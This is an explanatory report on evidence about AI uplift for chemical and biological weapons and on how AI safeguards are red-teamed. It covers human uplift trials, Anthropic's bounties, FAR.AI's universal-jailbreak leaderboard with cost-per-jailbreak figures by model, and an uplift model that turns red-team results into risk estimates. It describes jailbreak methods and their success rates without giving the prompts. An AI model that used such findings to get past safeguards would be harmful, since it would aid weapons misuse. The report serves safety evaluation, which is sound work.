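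The participants used commercial models with their normal safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, so the results are probably close to what a pre-mitigation model would give. (Giving no indication of difficulty is weaker than saying there was none.)

AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology design exercise. Participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. All of them were given the published paper on which the exercise was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. If so, a good part of the uplift on the other sets came from searching and summarising. But this result is less reliable than the others, because some participants were missing part of the instructions and models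 sometimes refused to help.

### Planning an attack

Planning a whole project is harder than answering a question. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, and they tested a frontier model that had not yet been released. Earlier planning studies were much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one by Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people in each group, and none by six other developers. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND study with 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, which found no significant difference.

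Each participant in the Amazon study worked on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. In all but the nuclear scenario, the imaginary attacker was a lone man with $7,500. One group planned with only a search engine, and another had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which the model had contributed to.

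The researchers decided in advance to count uplift as "material" only if the model improved at least one measure of plan quality by a statistically significant amount of at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test. In biology, the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level for 19% of the plans made with its help, but the plans themselves were not materially better than those made with a search engine. The experts' lowest average estimate of the chance of delivering a working weapon was 7%, for the biological plans, compared with 23% for the radiological ones.

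The test is demanding, and a model that fails it may still have helped. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of existing plans, but this did not count as material uplift under the rule. The result might have been different under a rule that accepted improvement on either comparison. All the scores are experts' predictions, since nobody carried out the plans.

In response to the result, Amazon trained the model to resist the radiological requests that had caused concern and updated its content moderation. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer met the thresholds when they tested it again. A developer could hardly target its safeguards this precisely unless it had first tested the model without them.

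### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from Active Site, a non-profit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and AI. The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory.

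The five tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them no training beyond safety and a four-hour introduction to AI. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People had feared that the group with AI would do better. It did slightly worse, but the difference is far too small to mean anything.

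The AI group did better on other measures. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start and make more progress, but few of them reached the end.

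Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. But the researchers designed this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint.

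### What the trial rules out

The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Only about 6% of each group did, which left very few successes to compare. They calculate that a trial like theirs would have detected an effect only about 36% of the time if AI had doubled the odds of success, and about three-quarters of the time if it had tripled them.

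By a standard calculation, a study would need about 320 people in each group, around four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Recruiting 640 people for eight weeks of laboratory work would be very expensive. Choosing tasks that more novices can finish, or giving them more time, might be cheaper.

The trial does rule out some of the more alarming possibilities. AI didn't turn most of these participants into competent virologists, since 73 of the 77 failed to complete the core tasks. Even allowing for chance, the completion rate for similar people in the same conditions would probably be below about 13%. The pooled analysis also makes it unlikely that AI multiplied success on a typical task by more than 2.6.

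An inability argument needs an upper limit of this kind. A statistically non-significant result can't support such a limit, because a trial with three participants would also produce one. A developer who wanted to use the Active Site trial would have to argue that a 2.6-fold increase is tolerable, which depends on how many people are trying to build weapons and how much harm they could do.

The conditions differed from a real attempt in ways that could raise or lower the limit. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials or connect the tasks into a single project, all of which would make a real novice's job harder. But they couldn't study at home, ask anyone for advice or carry on after eight weeks.

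Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, told Hindustan Times that the success of any novices at all should not be dismissed. This is a fair point about how hard the work is, but it doesn't show that AI makes the work easier, since more of the successful novices were in the group without AI.

### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

The obvious explanation is that AI helps with thinking, but laboratory work also takes manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws roughly this conclusion from the two February studies, suggesting that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The Active Site trial gives this some support. It is hard to learn from text what healthy cells look like, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

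But it can't be the whole explanation, because the Amazon study involved no laboratory work and still found no material uplift in biology. The studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but the results may differ partly because answering a question written by an expert is different from managing one's own project. An exam question contains the relevant facts, uses the right vocabulary and has an answer. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter, so may leave out the one that the model needs.

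Novices also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert would notice many of these errors, but a novice might order the wrong material and lose a week. This may be why the participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least, and why the AI group thought AI was less useful in the eighth week than in the second.

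Even on written tests, people often didn't use the models as well as they could have. On one set of molecular biology questions, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model on its own scored 49.2%. A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps a particular person, although the difference should shrink as people get used to the models or as models get better at prompting users for missing information.

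Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see where people had gone wrong, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and assemble them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the difficulty appeared to be in the manual work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished, about twice the rate that the original count implied.

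Choosing the pieces can be done entirely on a computer, so a better model could have helped. That makes the trial less reassuring than it first appeared, because developers can fix wrong advice more easily than a lack of manual skill. But the 41% may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may have been more careful. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the bench anyway.

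### Why results from 2025 have dated

For most of the trial, participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that set those participants back most, and that they handle badly written questions better. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, scores on its index of several biology tests have also kept rising with each generation of models, even when refusals count against a model.

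Many of the older tests can no longer measure this progress. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that many test tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have quickly reached top scores on the publicly described tests, and that developers reveal so little about most of the others that outsiders can't tell what they measure.

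None of this shows how much a late-2026 model would help a novice in the lab. Better advice should help, and the effect is unlikely to have shrunk since 2025. Active Site has planned a follow-up trial, and Hindustan Times reported in May that it was due to be published later in 2026. The first trial took about six months to publish, and four stronger models came out in that time, so the follow-up will probably also cover models that developers have already replaced.

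### How worried to be

The sceptics' case rests mainly on the laboratory result. Torres himself thinks it should reduce concern about people with no scientific background. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, argues that anyone who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Experts might recognise bad advice, but they still get it. Anthropic found that its models helped people with PhDs work faster and write better protocols for complex virology experiments. But Hindustan Times reports that every protocol contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. One evaluator said some of the steps Mythos suggested would "actually guarantee failure".

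People on the precautionary side reply that the barrier the sceptics rely on is lower than it looks. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the manual techniques. They point to the 7,500 students who enter a synthetic biology competition each year, and to teenagers who have edited bacteria at home.

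The trial gives them some support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, though the researchers had expected that task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But the later tasks were harder than expected, and students in a competition usually have mentors and a working laboratory. The disagreement is largely about whether the easiest dangerous project is more like growing cells or the later tasks. Public evidence can't settle this, and researchers have good reasons not to publish the details that would.

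The two sides also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that many people may have the motive for mass killing and lack only an easy way to do it. A 14% chance that AI doesn't help novices wouldn't reassure someone who shares this worry. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should either demonstrate that their models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or adopt much stronger safeguards. A sceptic could reply that nobody can prove such a negative, and that strict safeguards would certainly hinder biologists for an uncertain benefit. But a developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't give meaningful help has accepted the burden of proof, and a trial of last year's models isn't enough to meet it.

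The emphasis on novices may be a mistake. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience thinks that people with advanced biology degrees may gain more from AI, since they already have the manual skills and can recognise some of the errors. Torres says researchers still lack good data on whether the greatest danger comes from trained biologists or from people unusually good at using AI. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, so a modest uplift for them could matter more or less than a large one for novices.

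### What developers have concluded

Anthropic gave up part of its inability argument in May 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 said that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would give novices dangerous help. Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous, but released it with ASL-3 safeguards because of this uncertainty.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons and keeps the older test of whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's documents, records that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" this threshold in the spring of 2026. CB-2 covers novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the test for CB-2 is whether a model can replace a well-resourced team's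 scarcest experts.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The system card, *Claude Fable 5*, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, would give only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, though with some uncertainty.

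For known weapons, then, Anthropic no longer claims that its most capable models are too weak to be dangerous, and its case for their safety depends on the safeguards. For novel weapons, it still argues partly that the models aren't capable enough. The tests behind that claim use experts rather than novices. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results for Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026. Teams of specialists had 16 hours to work with the model on scenarios that stood in for weapons research. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants said they couldn't have done the work in 16 hours without the model.

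Those savings are large, but they are estimates by graders and participants, not measured differences from a control group. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were and misjudge which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

thezvi agrees with the conclusion but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have led to a different one. The number of days saved nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 without changing the verdict. If the feasibility score is what matters, Anthropic could say in advance how high it would have to be, as Amazon did with its 10% rule. The threshold itself has also changed, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the one for novel weapons. The verdicts from June and November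 may therefore not answer quite the same question.

Other developers are also looking beyond novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory evaluations that OpenAI reports for its latest model. The model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments in one, invents new methods in computational biology in another, and carries out simulated laboratory work in the third. These evaluations may give early warning of a model that could contribute to weapons research. But all three measure what the model can do by itself, and evidence from the past two years suggests that this can differ greatly from what it enables a person to do.

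## How is the difficulty of getting past safeguards measured?

If a developer can't argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, it has to show that its safeguards are hard to get past. The usual method is to pay people to attack the safeguards and record how long they take and how many harmful requests they get answered. This gives an estimate of the evasion cost, which is the time or money someone needs to get a given number of harmful requests answered despite the safeguards.

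*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an imaginary developer worried about misuse by novices could measure how hard its safeguards are to get past. Experts write a set of harmful requests, a red team tries to get them answered, graders score the answers for usefulness, and the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time each person spent. A careless choice at any of these steps can make weak safeguards look strong.

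### Choosing the requests

The requests have to represent everything an attacker might need to ask. This is manageable for a single route to a single weapon, but cyberattacks can take so many routes that no list could cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest picking requests that should be unusually easy to get answered, for example because they resemble legitimate work. If the red team can't get answers to those, it probably can't get answers to the others.

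The measured difficulty depends heavily on which requests are tested. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test by Anthropic in which red-teamers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 30 of their reports contained a useful answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. A developer that tested only the hardest question would have badly overestimated how difficult its safeguards were to get past.

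Anthropic chose questions whose answers would not be hazardous in themselves, so that a successful red-teamer wouldn't get instructions for making part of a weapon. This is sensible, but it assumes that the safeguards treat harmless substitutes the same way as hazardous questions.

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, used a much larger set of 360 requests, with 72 in each of five domains. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and the other half were less technical but plainly malicious. Two outside specialists rated each technical request. They partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have industrial uses. If a model answers an ambiguous request, the developer may have decided to allow it, so the safeguards may not have failed. To check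 for this, FAR.AI asked the models whether each request was harmful, and the models classified nearly every request as harmful or blocked it.

### Recruiting and paying the red team

A red team fairly represents real adversaries if its members are at least as skilled as the people the developer is worried about, try as hard, and can use the same resources. Clymer and colleagues are concerned with a novice who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on an attempt. Their red team can therefore use whatever the novice could, including other AI models, social media and jailbreaks sold on black markets. It also knows at least as much about the safeguards as the novice would.

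The testers' incentives need as much care as their skill. In the same example, the developer pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for getting more requests answered, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. It also runs a public bounty that pays only for success. None of the contractors should own shares in the company, because breaking the safeguards may delay a release that would profit them as shareholders.

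The red team also gets some advantages that a novice would lack. Its members can start with the easiest requests and ignore the order in which a real project would need the answers. They also find out whether each answer is right. Clymer and colleagues call such choices conservative, because they make the safeguards look weaker than they would be against one novice. (They also warn that too many conservative choices would produce false alarms and burden companies for no reason.)

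Other differences favour the real adversaries. They can break the law, for instance by buying stolen identity documents, whereas a developer can only ask experts to estimate how much that would help. There are also far more of them. A developer might hire fifty contractors, but millions of people use a popular chatbot, and only one of them has to find a way past the safeguards and publish it. So a red team may be less likely than the public to find one, even if each member is much more skilled than a typical novice.

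Anthropic's 2025 test had 800 applicants. The company invited 405 of them and estimates that 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 for each of the estimated 4,720 hours of work. That is not much for a skilled attacker, although the top prize may have been a stronger motive than the average. Sharma and colleagues point out that answers could win the prize with half the detail an unguarded model would give, so nobody had a financial reason to look for anything better.

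### Grading the answers

A jailbreak can get past safeguards and still produce a useless answer, so graders compare each answer with what the model would have written without safeguards, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (just as helpful). In Anthropic's automated version, unguarded models answer each question, another model turns their answers into a rubric of important points, and a grader checks how many of those points the red-teamer's answer contains. An answer succeeds if it earns at least half of the unguarded model's score.

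Red-teamers soon learned to exploit the grader. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers in 2025 were much less useful than their scores suggested, because they met the rubric's criteria without giving much dangerous detail. Such errors make safeguards look weaker than they are, while a grader that misses successful attacks makes them look stronger.

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. In Anthropic's later tests, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions in normal use, but only 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with another. A jailbroken answer can therefore be detailed and relevant but wrong. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so developers probably shouldn't count on wrong answers for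 protection.

It is harder to decide how much to tell the red team about its results. A developer can imitate the position of a novice, who may lose weeks to a wrong answer, by keeping the correct answers secret and penalising wrong submissions. But the same people may attack the system for months, and they will eventually know the answers anyway. As a compromise, Anthropic in 2025 told people which of their answers had passed and, for most of the programme, let them try once more.

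### Plotting effort against results

Suppose a red-teamer works on one company's safeguards for 40 hours without success, then finds a universal jailbreak and gets 30 requests answered in the next two hours. A curve of requests answered over time would stay flat for 40 hours and then rise almost vertically. Another red-teamer, testing a different company's safeguards, never finds a general method and needs two hours for each request. That curve would rise steadily and reach 30 after 60 hours.

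The second company's safeguards look better on average, because each answer takes 2 hours to get rather than 1.4. However, someone who needs only five answers could get them from the second company in 10 hours, and would need more than 40 hours with the first. But if the universal jailbreak leaks, everyone else can skip the 40 hours. A single average doesn't show these differences, so Clymer and colleagues want a separate curve for each red-teamer.

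The developer then combines the curves into a trend, extends it beyond the test period, and uses it to estimate risk. Some of this is guesswork, because if a person gives up after 50 hours without succeeding, the developer knows only that they would have needed more than 50 hours.

Account bans complicate the timing. If the developer kept banning its red team, the team would spend its days opening new accounts and would find few jailbreaks. In the example, the developer instead tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds the delay a ban would have caused. A separate team estimates that delay by trying to get around the identity checks. The test also has to account for repairs to the safeguards. A real attacker may need only a few answers a day, so the developer might fix a jailbreak before the attacker has got many answers from it, whereas a red-teamer could get through the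 whole list in an afternoon. The imaginary developer therefore updates its safeguards every 24 hours or after every three successful answers, whichever comes first.

Even the number of hours people spent on the 2025 test is uncertain. Anthropic estimated it by dividing its usage logs into blocks of time, counting the blocks in which each person had used the system, and adjusting the total using surveys. The 90% confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys may have inflated the estimate.

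### What Anthropic's red teams found

None of the 113 reports in the 2025 test contained useful answers to all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the graders required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five. One report seemed to have succeeded completely, but this was because of a fault in Anthropic's setup that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. An attacker wouldn't care whether the classifier or the setup had failed, so it is important to test the whole system as users will encounter it.

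The safeguards in that test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which would have made the product close to unusable. Anthropic then built a version, focused on chemical weapons, that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but tested it with automated attacks instead of the red team. The thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems.

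*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, reports both measurements for the same systems. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions, and a jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it produced useful answers to more than five.

| Safeguards | Red-team attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
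| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The last row shows the system that Anthropic designed for production. The red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls these the strongest results of the four, and the rate of about 0.5 high-risk jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts is the lowest in the table.

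However, a rate based on one success is very uncertain. If the production system were no better than the separate classifiers in the first row, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. If it were only as good as the system in the third row, that chance would be nearly 50%. These calculations assume the attempts are independent, but one person may make thousands of similar attempts, and correcting for that would probably weaken the comparison further. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between tests. The evidence that the production system takes little computation to run and rarely refuses is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break than the two systems before it.

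To measure the production system's refusal rate, Anthropic ran the classifiers on a month of real traffic and found that they would have refused one request in 2,000. This figure includes any justified refusals, so the rate of false refusals across all traffic can't be higher, though it may well be higher for biologists and chemists.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

Companies are hard to compare when each one tests its own models. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI gave the same test to leading models from four companies. It had collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and written software to combine them. FAR.AI made 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. It then ran all 1,500 against each model.

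The test accompanies FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed kinds can reliably make it help with CBRNE weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that a model may still be insecure even if it passes. If a model fails, it is vulnerable to methods that other companies already know how to stop, so its developer can't easily claim the failure was unavoidable.

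To save money, FAR.AI tested the combinations in stages. Each combination first had to get answers to at least four of eight requests in a domain, then to half of another 24. FAR.AI tried those that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attempts | Average cost of finding one by random search | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-built attempts |
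|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | About $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | About $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 | 0 |

The difference between the companies is too large for any plausible change to the method to remove. The jailbreaks one person chose, without tailoring them to Grok, worked on it 77% of the time in at least one domain. Grok also answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once when FAR.AI sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each answered one, and Claude answered none.

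Biology was an exception, as random search found no universal jailbreak for it in any of the four models. Expert-built attempts also produced none for biology in Grok 4.5, although they had produced ten for Grok 4.3. The $58 jailbreaks for Grok were for other domains. Even the companies with weak safeguards seem to have put more work into biology, where the potential harm is greatest.

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), combines the results of the two searches to report 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. But many of these share most of their parts, and an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a single attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable, with an allowance for near-duplicates. Excluding biology, the estimates range from $102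 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. An attacker who skipped the cheap preliminary tests would pay several times more.

All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they cover fees for using the models but not wages. A novice starting with nothing would have to build or buy something similar, including a way to tell good answers from bad ones. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. But the $14,200 figure can't be used to rank the models that withstood the test, because it is a statistical lower limit that FAR.AI gives wherever random search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology.

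The grading was automatic, and FAR.AI checked it against people's judgements of 600 responses. The grader rarely counted a failure as a success, but it missed 23.6% of the true successes. If the grader missed the same share everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, just above the 75% cut-off for counting as universal. In biology the grader missed a third of the true successes, so a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and would usually not count as universal.

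That calculation is rough because the sample deliberately included similar numbers of apparent successes and failures from the weaker models, so the miss rate in the full test could differ. The calculation also relies entirely on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, because the people checking found no true successes among 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Still, it suggests that the counts for Grok and Gemini are too low, and that the zeros for biology are less reassuring than they look.

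Neither the grader nor the FAR.AI reviewers who checked it assessed whether the answers were scientifically correct. The reviewers were experts in red-teaming, and they judged whether a response was specific enough for a scientist to assess. Some of the "successful" jailbreaks may therefore have produced useless instructions, although this could hardly explain the difference between 385 and zero.

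### What a null result shows

FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations on Claude Fable 5, and none was a universal jailbreak. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of working, all 1,000 would fail only about 5% of the time, so the test rules out a success rate above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, when every attempt fails, this upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts.

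FAR.AI's building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the 1,000 attempts had been a uniform random sample from 100 million combinations, the result would not be surprising even if as many as 0.3% of those combinations, or 300,000, worked.

The real sample wasn't uniform. FAR.AI spread its attempts about evenly over 23 basic strategies and then drew the other parts independently. The 0.3% limit still applies to the average success rate when each strategy has equal weight. But the strategies may not all have the same number of valid combinations, so converting the limit into a count requires knowing how many each has. If the working jailbreaks were concentrated in a strategy with unusually many combinations, there could be more than 300,000 working jailbreaks.

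Because the attempts were spread out, FAR.AI also tried each strategy only about 43 times. Suppose that 5% of the combinations using one strategy worked. There would still be about an 11% chance that all 43 attempts failed, yet an attacker who concentrated on that strategy would need only about 20 attempts on average to succeed.

A test can also miss jailbreaks that a more persistent attacker would find. If one random combination in 10,000 worked, a test of 1,000 would find nothing about 90% of the time, but an attacker who made 100,000 attempts would find about ten. The zero also refers only to universal jailbreaks. A method that worked on half of the requests in a domain would not count, although it might be enough for someone who needs 30 answers out of 100.

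The 500 expert-built attempts don't support a similar calculation, because one person chose them and they aren't a random sample. They are probably still the more persuasive evidence. The same attempts found 385 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 231 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, so finding none in Claude and GPT probably doesn't mean the test was bad. Claude and GPT evidently have defences that the other two models lack against common methods.

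The test can't show how those defences would hold up against uncommon methods. Every attempt was fixed in advance and didn't adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them thousands of times would have cost too much, and they say such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. A determined attacker has only one or two models to break, so the expense would matter less.

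In 569,000 attempts on a system of two Anthropic classifiers run in sequence, bounty participants found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* discloses in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was a fair indication of what its participants could do in the time they spent, but it didn't show that no such jailbreak existed.

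### How long experts take

The UK's AI Security Institute reports how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. It began testing leading models in November 2023 and published the trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The time rose from minutes in earlier tests to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). Computer Weekly reports that this increase happened over multiple generations of models. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some method.

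A fortyfold increase in the time needed to get past safeguards is an impressive trend, but the resulting barrier can still be weak. For example, an increase from ten minutes would bring the time to less than seven hours. A skilled attacker could do that in a day, and a funded group could pay for many such days.

A more recent figure comes from *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times article in The Indian Express. It reports that the institute's red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The article doesn't describe the method as universal, so the figure can't simply be added to the earlier trend. It also doesn't name the model, which may not be one that FAR.AI tested. FAR.AI's fixed attacks got nothing from OpenAI's models that summer, but that doesn't show that experts can't get past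 their safeguards.

The institute's hours and the 1,736 that Anthropic reports measure different things. Anthropic adds up the time of everyone who took part, including those who found nothing, while the institute measures how long a specialist team takes to succeed. The most comparable figure in Anthropic's data is the 30 hours that went into the single high-risk jailbreak, which didn't get answers to all eight questions. The institute's specialists also have their own software and experience from earlier models, and the institute's hours presumably don't include the time it took to acquire them.

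The bounty may be the better guide for claims about novices, as long as no expert publishes a method, while the institute's hours are more relevant to claims about funded groups, which could hire people with skills similar to those of the institute's team. Both measurements go out of date quickly. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told the New York Times, in the article that The Indian Express republished, that companies try to fix the problems his team reports. A published figure may therefore describe safeguards that the company has already changed.

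## How is measured difficulty turned into an estimate of risk?

If a red-teamer needed 30 hours to find a jailbreak, the risk of releasing the model still depends on how long the people who would misuse it are willing to work, how much the AI would help them once they are past the safeguards, and how much damage they would do if they succeeded. Thirty hours might deter most of these people or almost none of them, so a developer can't judge from that figure alone whether its model is safe to release.

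Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in an "uplift model", a short calculation that converts a red team's results into expected harm. The AI Security Institute, which collaborated on the work, describes the model as a concrete way, though not the only one, to connect safeguard tests to release decisions.

### What goes into the calculation

The calculation covers one route to one kind of large-scale harm, attempted by novices. There are seven inputs:

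- **a** is the expected number of attempts per year.
- **D** is the expected damage from each successful attempt, in deaths or dollars.
- **f(t)** describes how much time actors will invest, for example what share of them would give up after three months.
- **p_none(t)** is the chance of success for someone who invests time t without the AI.
- **p_pre(t)** is the same chance with the pre-mitigation model.
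- **Q** is the number of harmful requests an actor would make per month if the AI answered all of them.
- **E(r)** is the evasion cost, measured here as the total time an actor spends getting past safeguards to have r requests answered.

Threat specialists estimate the first four quantities. They also estimate p_pre and Q, aided by tests of what the AI can do. Only E(r) comes from the red team.

Expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

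> R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral takes the chance of success at each length of time, weights it by the share of actors who invest that long, and adds up the results. The developer does this once with p_none, which gives the harm to expect without the AI, and once with p_post, the chance of success with the safeguarded AI. The difference is the uplift:

> Uplift = R(post) − R(none)

(The published formula for R(none) contains p_pre instead of p_none. This must be a misprint, because the definitions require p_none, and with p_pre in its place no safeguarded AI could ever show a positive uplift.)

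No experiment measures p_post directly. Clymer and colleagues derive it from p_pre by adding the evasion cost to the time an attempt takes:

> p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose an actor makes 10 requests a month, and three months with the unguarded AI (30 requests) gives a 0.5% chance of success. If getting those 30 answers past the safeguards takes another three months, the actor needs six months to reach the same 0.5%. The answers are just as useful when they arrive, so safeguards reduce risk in this calculation only because they delay the answers and some people stop before they have enough.

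### A worked example

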